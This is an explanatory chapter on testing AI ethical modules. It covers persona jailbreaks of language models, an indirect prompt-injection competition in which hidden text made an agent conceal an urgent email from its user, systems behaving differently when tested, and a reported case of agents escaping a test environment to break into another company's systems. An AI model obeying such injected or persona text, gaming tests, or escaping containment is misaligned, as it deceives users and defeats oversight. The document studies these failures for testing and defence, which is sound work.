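If a language model learned its ethics through training, an attacker can try to override them without editing any code. In a persona attack, the attacker writes text instructing the model to adopt an identity or outlook that conflicts with its training. The text could be in a user's message, a document the model retrieves, or the output of another program.

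Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested three fairly small models from 2024: Google's Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Singh trained them on repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. The study compared four versions of each model: one with no extra training, one rewarded only for points in the game, one rewarded for points and moral actions, and one rewarded for points and moral reasoning, which another language model graded.

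The five attacks were an appeal to practical results, a claim of expert authority, a ruthless fictional character for the model to play, a claim that the model's ethics had been switched off, and a claim that immoral choices were the truly ethical ones. Singh applied them to 30 short scenarios. In one, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits to be served. Each scenario offers four choices, which Singh's group rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The agent's score is the average rating, and lower is better.

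Every version scored below 0.09 without an attack. The table shows how much the scores rose under attack. The last column, which is not in the paper, is based on the attack that raised each agent's score most.

| Model | Training | Average rise over five attacks | Rise under the most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 0.162 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Moral reasoning | 0.031 | 0.093 |
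| Gemma-2-9B | None | 0.180 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Moral reasoning | 0.061 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moral reasoning | 0.027 | 0.079 |

On average, training the largest model made the attacks about five times less effective. But an attacker can choose the attack that works best, and the improvement against that attack is a little over twofold. By this measure, training did not improve the two smaller models. Their small increases in the last column could easily be chance, since each figure is based on 30 scenarios.

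The fictional-character attack was the most effective against all three trained models in the table. The trained 27B and 9B models resisted the other four attacks almost completely, so their averages are good even though one attack worked. An average is a suitable measure when threats arrive at random, but when someone can try all five attacks, the result for the most effective one matters most.

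### When is a difference in accuracy real?

Singh also gave the models 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. Half concern common-sense morality and half concern duties. The untrained 27B model got 156 right, or 78%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different it might be. The Wilson method, which Singh uses, gives the 95% interval as

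[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.78, n = 200 and z = 1.96, this is 0.775 ± 0.057, or 71.8% to 83.2%.

| Training of the 27B model | No attack | Practical results | Authority | Fictional character | Ethics switched off | Immoral as ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 69.5% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| Moral actions | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
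| Moral reasoning | 66.5% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% | 75.5% |

Of the untrained model's five scores under attack, only the 69.5% for the fictional character lies outside the interval. Even that is not quite conclusive, because the score under attack is uncertain too. With two separate samples of this size, a difference would have to be about 8.6 points to be conclusive, and this one is 8.5. Since the model answered the same questions both times, comparing the answers question by question might show whether the difference is real. Without any attack, moral training lowered the model's score by 11.5 points, which is clearly more than chance.

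Singh notes that the trained models were slightly more robust on these questions, because their accuracy rose by about 2.6 points under attack while the untrained model's fell by 1.1. Both changes could easily be due to chance. The untrained model also got more questions right than the trained ones under every attack, so reporting only the change in accuracy would make the less accurate models look better.

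Oddly, telling a trained model to prefer immoral choices raised its accuracy to 75%. Perhaps training had made it call too many harmless actions immoral, and the attack countered that tendency. Counting harmless actions called immoral separately from immoral actions called harmless would show whether that happened.

### Attacks that the agent has practised on

In a larger follow-up, Singh trained new versions of the 27B model and inserted attacks into a quarter of the training games. The test had 205 scenarios, each repeated five times. The average increase shrank from 0.175 for the untrained model to 0.030 with moral-reasoning rewards, a 5.8-fold improvement. For the fictional character, it shrank from 0.220 to 0.122, only a 1.8-fold improvement.

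As a control, Singh inserted the attacks in the same way but gave random rewards. The average rise was 0.168, about the same as with no training, so exposure to the attacks was not enough. The moral rewards therefore seem to matter, but Singh did not test a judge that rewarded some other kind of careful reasoning, which might have had a similar effect.

Four of the five test attacks were of types used in the model's training. The fifth used a character that Singh had deliberately held back, and it was the only attack that still worked well. The model scored 0.167 with the new character, compared with 0.048 on the generic role-play used in training and 0.045 without any attack. A tester who reused only the training attacks would have reported almost complete resistance. The character's absence from training does not fully explain the gap, because earlier models trained without any attacks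 showed a similar one.

Singh also tried a simpler defence, an instruction to put ethics above any persona. For the 27B models, it reduced the effect of the fictional character by 1% to 14%. For the two smaller models, it made the scores worse in six of eight cases, although many of the differences were small.

All these attacks were fixed texts. Singh argues that the results are an upper bound on how effective persona attacks can be, because the attacks went into the system message, where instructions have the most influence. The system message may be the most effective place for an attack, but results from fixed texts can't set an upper bound for other wording. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack in response, could read a refusal and try something else.

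### What to report

Fixed attacks are still useful because they take little effort to run, and a team can repeat them after every update to check whether anything has got worse. But a developer who knows the list of attacks can adjust a system until it passes. In recent work on language models, researchers have repeatedly found that defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them.

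Many attacks also need several steps. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a tool that pressures an agent over a whole conversation, for example by falsely claiming authority or presenting a refused request in a new way. It links each judgement to the turn where the behaviour occurred. If ALMI twice refuses to fetch a biscuit and then fetches one, this record shows which request succeeded. The tool draws its challenges from a prepared library that experts can add to, so its results depend on what the library contains. Bousetouane works for the company behind the tool, and independent results would be better evidence of how well it finds faults.

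Whatever the method, the report should state what the attacker knew and how many attempts they made. Somebody who has read ALMI's rules knows about the midnight reset, which a visitor would have to discover. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Success per attempt can also hide very different situations. Suppose 100 testers make 50 attempts each, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed.

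| How the 100 successes are spread | Success per attempt | Testers who succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| By chance among all the testers | 2% | About 64% |
| Two testers succeed every time | 2% | 2% |

If every tester occasionally defeats the rules, most people who keep trying will get through, and a developer might respond by limiting repeated attempts. That limit would do nothing if only two of 100 testers get through but have a method that always works, which they could teach to the other 98. The report should therefore give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of testers who succeeded, and say how many attempts each successful tester needed.

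Singh's average scores don't show how often an attack succeeds, either per attempt or per attacker. A score of 0.125 could mean a mild lapse in every scenario or a serious one in a few. Counting the scenarios in which the agent switched to a harmful choice would give the success rate per attempt. Measuring the rate per attacker would require people, or programs acting for them, who could keep trying.

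Finally, the report needs to count wrongful refusals, because a module that refuses every request would also resist every attack. Suppose a stricter version of a governor blocks 95% of attacks but also refuses 30% of honest requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the governor refuses about 300 honest requests for each attack it stops. That might be tolerable if people are asking for biscuits. For emergency calls, it would be far worse than the attacks, and the attackers' overall success rate would not reveal the problem. After a grandchild fools ALMI as a joke, the family may want it to be harder to fool, and the developers might make it wait for a second sign of injury before it calls. A tester who then stages another joke should also simulate a real fall in which the user can't answer.

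## What passing tests show about rare failures at scale

Suppose a governor passes all 3,000 of its tests, and a manufacturer installs it in care robots that together make 10 million decisions a year. The test results are compatible with no failures in that year, but also with about 10,000.

### How to work out the bound

Let *p* be the chance that the governor fails in a randomly chosen situation. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any failure rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

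p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper confidence bound. The probability that the true rate is below this bound also depends on what else the tester knows about the governor, so it is not necessarily 95%.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million decisions. To lower the bound to less than one expected failure, the manufacturer would need about 30 million clean tests. Even then, a governor that failed at exactly the bounding rate would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the year. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 584 million clean tests.

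A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate considerably, to about 4.74/*n*. At that rate, *n* tests would produce one failure or none 5% of the time.

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Bound | Failures in 10 million decisions at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n = 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n = 0.16% | 15,800 |
| 2 | 6.30/n = 0.21% | 21,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n = 0.26% | 25,800 |

A tester who sees one failure needs 4,744 tests in total to reach the same bound on the failure rate as 3,000 tests with no failures. The tester should set the number of tests in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high. Repairing the fault and rerunning the same 3,000 cases doesn't restore the original bound. The programmer wrote the repair to pass the failed case, so the tester needs new cases.

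### What counts as another test

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the oracle detects every failure. All three assumptions are hard to meet when testing ethical modules.

Fixed rule code normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, so running one case 3,000 times tests no more than running it once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why such code can still have a failure rate. A program is either right or wrong for a given input and internal state, but the inputs it receives in use vary by chance, so the tester is sampling situations. If there are only eight possible situations, as in the rehabilitation robot's rule S2, the tester can run them all and doesn't need the formula.

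Repeating a test helps with a language model, whose answers can vary, but only for the situation repeated. Suppose a tester runs 30 situations 100 times each and sees no failures. That is 3,000 passes, but if some situations make the model fail every time, the relevant *n* is 30, and as many as 9.5% of situations could be ones where it always fails.

Failures also cluster by place. A television that interferes with speech recognition in one home will do so all evening. If the 3,000 tests came from ten homes, they provide only ten chances to find a problem that depends on the home, and the upper bound on the share of affected homes is 26%.

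Tests rarely contain the same mix of situations as real use. The smart home's failure to evacuate occurred only when a fire broke out in the dark. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 tests take place at night, while 20% of real decisions do. Thirty passes are consistent with a night-time failure rate as high as 9.5%, so the overall rate could be 1.9% even if the system never fails by day, which is 19 times the 0.1% bound the tester would report. The rehabilitation robot's random test cases have the same problem. By the formula, 750 passes give a bound of 0.4%, but that bound applies only if patients' conditions vary as randomly as those the test software generated.

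Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, cite a study of one driverless car company's expansion in San Francisco. In the early test areas, ordinary drivers had a lower crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in dense districts, and the baseline risk of their routes rose to over 30% above the average. A clean record in the early areas would have overstated the safety of the later service.

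Adaptive attackers break the assumption altogether, because they choose the situations in which the module fails.

### Systems that behave differently during a test

If an ethical module could detect when it was being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, even 30 million passes would put an upper limit only on its failure rate during tests, not in real use.

Code with fixed rules will behave differently under test only if somebody writes that behaviour in, or if a rule accidentally depends on something peculiar to the test, such as a simulator clock that always starts at midnight. A system that learns might come to depend on such details without anyone intending it.

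Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, propose hiding the tests from the system. Their "ethical core" runs in a software layer that the system can't reach. While the system keeps working, the core periodically copies it into a simulated world that matches current sensor data and gives the copy an ethically difficult situation. If the copy fails, the core shuts both down. They imagine a rescue robot that scores points for reporting wounded people and learns that it can score more by wounding healthy ones. The copy might do this in the simulation before the original injured anyone.

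Starting each test from the robot's actual surroundings would also make the tests more representative. But the design needs a simulation that the system can't distinguish from reality, and a scenario generator that can supply the right answer, which is the oracle problem again. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a system could hardly fake a pass, because solving an ethical scenario is much harder than generating one. This argument seems weak, since an honest system has to solve the same scenario, and if it can, so can a dishonest one that has detected the test. Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour.

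### Ten billion hours and eleven billion miles

Engineers faced the problem of scale well before anyone built care robots. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems such as flight controls, which are typically required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

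They also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already removed. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Their calculation has an exception that matters here. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, but some systems decide much less often. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement falls sharply:

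| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli don't find this very encouraging, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody also has to check every answer. Processing time is less of a problem for an ethical module, because its rules run quickly even though it may face a fall or a fire only a few times a year. At a tenth of a second each, one computer could run the 30 million tests for the care robots in 35 days. Checking the answers is harder, because a person who spent a minute on each would need about 250 working years. The tests therefore require an automatic oracle that people trust, as well as 30 million realistic situations.

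In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their reliability. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
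| The rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower and the test has an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the 3/*n* formula. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The miles needed grow quickly as the difference in safety between the cars and human drivers shrinks. Showing that the cars were only 5% safer would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

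Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor, Waymo, had reached 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). That is close to the 275 million miles in the first row, but those miles must be driven without a death, and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

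For the combined category, the evidence is now strong. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over its first 220 million miles, a difference of 47 crashes. Those figures imply about three crashes where about 50 would have been expected, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. The evidence for Atlanta alone is weak. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes there in 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same clean record. Quartz (2026) notes that all the miles come from pre-mapped urban roads, so even the combined result doesn't extend to rural roads.

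### Needing fewer tests

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, mathematical modelling, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Simulation makes it easy to run many tests, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulated world. For example, more runs of the grid model with two people in danger would only have made its over-optimistic result more precise.

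Proving part of a system correct can reduce the number of tests far more, because testers can then concentrate on the rest. Suppose a fall occurs in one of every 10,000 decisions, and a proof establishes that the robot always calls for help when its software reports a fall and the rules require a call. The robot can then miss a required call only if its software gets the facts wrong. If it correctly interprets all of 3,000 staged falls, the bound on its error rate is 0.1% of falls, or one in 10 million decisions. Reaching the same bound by testing randomly chosen decisions would take 30 million tests. This method requires testers to know how often people fall and to stage falls that resemble real ones, including those behind the sofa. The bound covers only missed calls, so separate tests are needed for whether the robot calls an ambulance when nobody has fallen.

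Tests of earlier versions can also lower the upper bound on the failure rate. If a previous version passed 27,000 representative tests and the new one passes 3,000, counting them all lowers the bound from 0.1% to 0.01%, but this assumes that nothing relevant has changed. Giving each old test half weight yields a bound of 0.018%. The choice of weight is a judgement, so testers should report it.

### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

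A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a small test set has not yet produced. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which made the models they tested.

Researchers can use a limited test set to forecast rare failures. For each prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that looks safe after one answer may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), take the ten highest scores in the test set, and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to forecast the score of the most dangerous prompt in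 a much larger set.

So −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The probabilities in the first two rows below are invented, and those in the last two follow from them.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the most dangerous one | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

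Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast probabilities for sets of up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the measured probabilities. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the measured value, as were 86% of those that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

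The forecasts' average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were wrong by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been wrong by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these errors concern very small probabilities, since the researchers were mostly measuring the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they counted any answer containing a key term. The average error there was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

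They also varied the system prompt and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were fairly accurate here too, but a model that picks the right option on a test may act differently when it has tools.

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolate by up to about three orders of magnitude. Going from 3,000 tests to 10 million decisions would require extrapolating slightly further. They expect the trend to continue, but checking it at the scale of real use would be too expensive. They also assume that later prompts resemble the test prompts and that nobody adapts their requests to the model's answers.

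The method doesn't transfer directly to fixed rule code, where the probability of failure in a fully specified situation is either 0 or 1. A tester could instead record a margin, such as how much of ALMI's four minutes remained when the call went out, and study how the smallest margin shrinks as the number of tests grows. This approach would need its own validation, and it would work only for faults where the margin shrinks gradually before the failure.

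### Releasing in stages

A developer can also gather the missing tests from real use, in stages. If each stage adds a third as many decisions as the governor has already handled without failure, the developer should expect about one new failure per stage if the true failure rate is at the upper bound. Starting from 3,000 clean tests, reaching 30 million clean decisions takes about 32 stages, or a little over seven months at one stage a week. If a failure occurs, the developer can stop while the fleet is still small.

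Real situations are more representative than invented ones, though the first households to volunteer may be healthier or better staffed than later ones. Failures also have to be noticed and reported. If people report only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* situations with no reports is about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. People complain about an unwanted ambulance, but the system's failure to call one may leave no trace, especially if the person on the floor later recovers or dies alone.

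*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, which supports the company's own claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US research organisation behind the study, could not calculate a rate for any other company, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo published its mileage. IIHS also judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police. Incident reports for ethical modules would likewise need to state how many decisions the modules made and use a consistent definition of failure.

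An average can also hide the cases that matter most. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. If developers published individual incidents alongside these figures, outsiders could see whether the failures share a cause.

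Monitoring can measure failures only after they happen. If the governor's true failure rate were 0.1%, a full year of monitoring would measure it very precisely, but by then the governor would have made 10,000 wrong decisions about real people. Near misses can give earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a language model is in use, and a care home could similarly track slow emergency calls. But slow calls would not have given warning of ALMI's failure to call for an unconscious user.

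## What a second, independent team adds

If the people who drafted ALMI's original fall rule also wrote its tests, and none of them thought of an unconscious user, the person on the floor would be able to answer the robot in every test. The team could run ten times as many tests and still not discover that the rule forbids a call for someone who can't speak.

Suppose that one decision in 1,000 involves a situation the team never considered, and that the governor always gets it wrong. After 3 million clean tests, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper bound of 0.0001%, or ten failures in 10 million decisions, but the governor would actually fail 10,000 times. By running more tests, the team would learn more only about the situations it had thought of.

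Members of a team can also share assumptions about facts and outcomes. People who leave a fact out of the rules, as the designers of Stanford's vaccine formula apparently did with exposure to the virus, will probably leave it out of their tests. A team that considers four minutes a reasonable wait for help will pass software that calls for help after three minutes and fifty seconds, however often it repeats the test.

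Mixing professions within the team helps, as it did for the 233 rules that Feng and colleagues checked. But even in a mixed team, people who have just agreed on a rule have trouble noticing its assumptions.

### One specification, 27 programs

Engineers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If they did, a system could run three independently written programs, take the majority answer, and almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

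Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they trusted because it had been through several million tests.

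Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given the programs' individual failure rates, there would have been about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The table shows how this affects a majority vote, which fails when at least two of the three programs fail. The figures for three programs are averages over every possible trio in the published results.

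| System | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Three programs voting, as measured | 37 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1 |

Adding two more programs cut the failure rate by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 600.

A tester is more likely to compare two programs and investigate whenever they disagree. In the same published results, a second program also failed in just under 2% of the cases where the first one did, so the comparison would have exposed at least 98% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the overlap would have been about 0.05%.

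The students tended to make mistakes in the same places. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that other programs shared. Knight and Leveson add in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that even faults that looked unrelated could make programs fail together. This happened because of what the programs were computing for a particular input, not because of any particular faulty line of code.

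Supporters of the voting method objected that a more disciplined development process would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They cited a NASA study of 20 programs, developed with a process close to the one their critics recommended, that also found that the programs did not fail independently. Voting among three of those programs still cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, so the second and third programs were again well worth having.

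Both studies used small programs for technical problems, so the exact factors don't carry over to ethical modules. Knight and Leveson also gave their students a clearer specification than most ethical rules provide, having first corrected ambiguities that an earlier team had found.

Two programmers implementing the rehabilitation robot's rule S2 might well read "unless" differently, and comparing their programs would then reveal the ambiguity. But two programmers implementing ALMI's original fall rule would both produce a robot that leaves an unconscious person on the floor. To find that fault, the second team has to start from the rule's purpose, preferably before seeing how the first team worded the rule.

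Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying this again now that language models have made programs cheap to write. A developer could have several models each write a governor from the same rules. But models with similar training may share more mistakes than the students did, so the developer should count how often the governors fail together before relying on a vote.

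### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Suppose two teams test the same governor separately. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 faults. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults are left, by capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

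Here the second team found 10 of the first team's 20 faults, or half. If it also found half of all the faults there are, its 15 must be half of the total:

total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

That leaves 5 faults that neither team found.

The calculation assumes that the second team was as likely to find a fault the first team had missed as one it had found. This is unlikely to be true, because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose there are really 60 faults, of which 12 are easy to find and 48 are hard.

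| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Found by the first team | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Found by the second team | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Found by both | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Found by neither | 0 | 35 | 35 |

The two lists are the same length as before and have the same overlap, so the estimate is still 30. The teams would report 5 remaining faults when there are 35. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy faults, which makes the search look more thorough than it was. Faults that neither team could imagine increase the error further, because adding 100 of them would not change the estimate.

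Knight and Leveson's results suggest that independent teams can make the same mistakes in practice. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. They later cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They think testers probably overlook the same things as programmers.

The estimate also depends heavily on which reports the teams count as the same fault. If the overlap were 12 faults instead of 10, only 2 would seem to remain, while an overlap of 8 would leave about 10. One team might report that ALMI doesn't call for help when the user is unconscious, and the other that it doesn't call when a user refuses help and then passes out. The teams should agree in advance on a rule for deciding whether such reports describe one fault or two, and keep their lists secret from each other until both have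 finished.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team concentrates on sensors and the other on rules, because they will find few faults in common. If the teams search in similar ways, the result is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 5 remaining faults is a good reason to keep looking, but the teams may have missed faults even when the estimate is zero.

### Ways of bringing in outsiders

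A developer can involve other people in several ways, and they differ in which of the first team's assumptions they can challenge.

| Form | What the outsiders start from | What they are well placed to find | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | The rules, code or proof | Coding faults, ambiguous rules, mistakes in a proof | Rules that are clear but wrong |
| External audit | Code, records and staff, within agreed limits | Differences between what the developer claims and what it does | Anything outside the agreed questions |
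| Flaw reporting | The product in ordinary use | Failures in situations nobody planned for | Failures nobody notices, such as a call that never went out |
| Public attack exercise | A copy of the system to attack, often for a prize | Ways to defeat the rules | Accidents, and scenarios the organisers left out |
| Review by affected people | The rules or sample decisions in plain language | Missing options and unacceptable outcomes | Coding faults |

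There is little direct evidence of what a second team adds when testing ethical modules. Dennis and colleagues know of no machine-ethics benchmark used outside the team that built it, so most of the evidence below comes from neighbouring fields.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable crashes, is the best illustration of a missing option. Tang and colleagues used it to justify some of their test relations. It collected close to 40 million decisions, each a choice between two outcomes that its designers had drawn. Berendt (2020), in *(De)constructing ethics for autonomous cars*, showed the experiment to four groups of 12 to about 40 people and asked them to look for its flaws. She calls this ethics pen-testing, after the penetration tests in which companies invite people to break into their computers.

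She recorded 27 distinct remarks, including limitations that the experimenters had named themselves. Participants asked why the car wasn't under a speed limit, why it couldn't hand control to the driver, and why the question assumed private cars and not public transport. These few dozen people were free to reject the question, so they could raise objections that no one could have expressed through the experiment's 40 million decisions.

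Some of the objections were weak. Participants hoped that an electric car could just stop, but Berendt explains that it needs about the same distance to stop as a petrol car, and that if it stopped almost instantly, the cars behind would crash into it. Outsiders need to learn enough about a system to criticise it well. Most of these participants were academics working in or around AI, and nearly all the comments came from men. A panel of cyclists, parents and wheelchair users would probably have raised other points.

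Public attack exercises provide much larger numbers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which people hid instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as an email or web page. In one scenario, the hidden text had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user.

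The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes totalled $40,000, or less than $5 per success, excluding the cost of running the models and the competition.

For every model, successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack counted as new, and some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Many of the successes may therefore have exploited the same few weaknesses, and the steady rise doesn't show that a larger crowd keeps finding new ones at the same rate. A small number of skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a developer may gain more from finding those people than from attracting a larger crowd.

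The participants were not entirely independent either. Several developers of the tested models helped design the scenarios, and each participant could change only the text in one marked place. They could therefore challenge the developers' assumptions about wording, but not about which situations matter. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports widespread policy violations by AI agents in an earlier competition.

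A rival company can also serve as the second team. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. This takes little extra work because the tests already exist, and each company has a reason to search thoroughly for problems. Rivals in the same industry may still overlook the same ones.

Flaw reporting draws on people who see a system every day, such as a care worker who finds the user on the floor and no call in the log. She needs to be able to report this without getting into trouble. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a safe harbour to protect people who test in good faith from such risks.

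The same paper cites a survey by Reuel and colleagues, who found that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impact. Two formally independent teams from similar places may still agree too readily on questions such as how much say a family should have in an old woman's care.

### Access, money and accidents

Developers often resist giving outsiders the access they request, because it may expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor loses without it. They trained auditing programs of different sizes and varied how many queries the programs could make and how much of the audited model's internals they could see.

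How much access to a model's internals helped depended on the task. For estimating whether a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, such access mattered less than the number of queries and the size of the auditing program. It was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer made a crucial difference, but access to more layers did not always help with types of lie that the auditing program hadn't seen before.

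An auditor could probably check whether a care robot treats people with different accents alike just by running enough cases. Checking that the developer's logs really come from the robot on sale would require more access. The evidence for both is indirect, since Goyal and colleagues used small artificial models for the first two tasks. Ethical modules have the advantage that a developer can hand over a page of written rules without revealing how the rest of the robot works.

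Outsiders have often had to accept tight limits. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they could address only seven questions agreed beforehand, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

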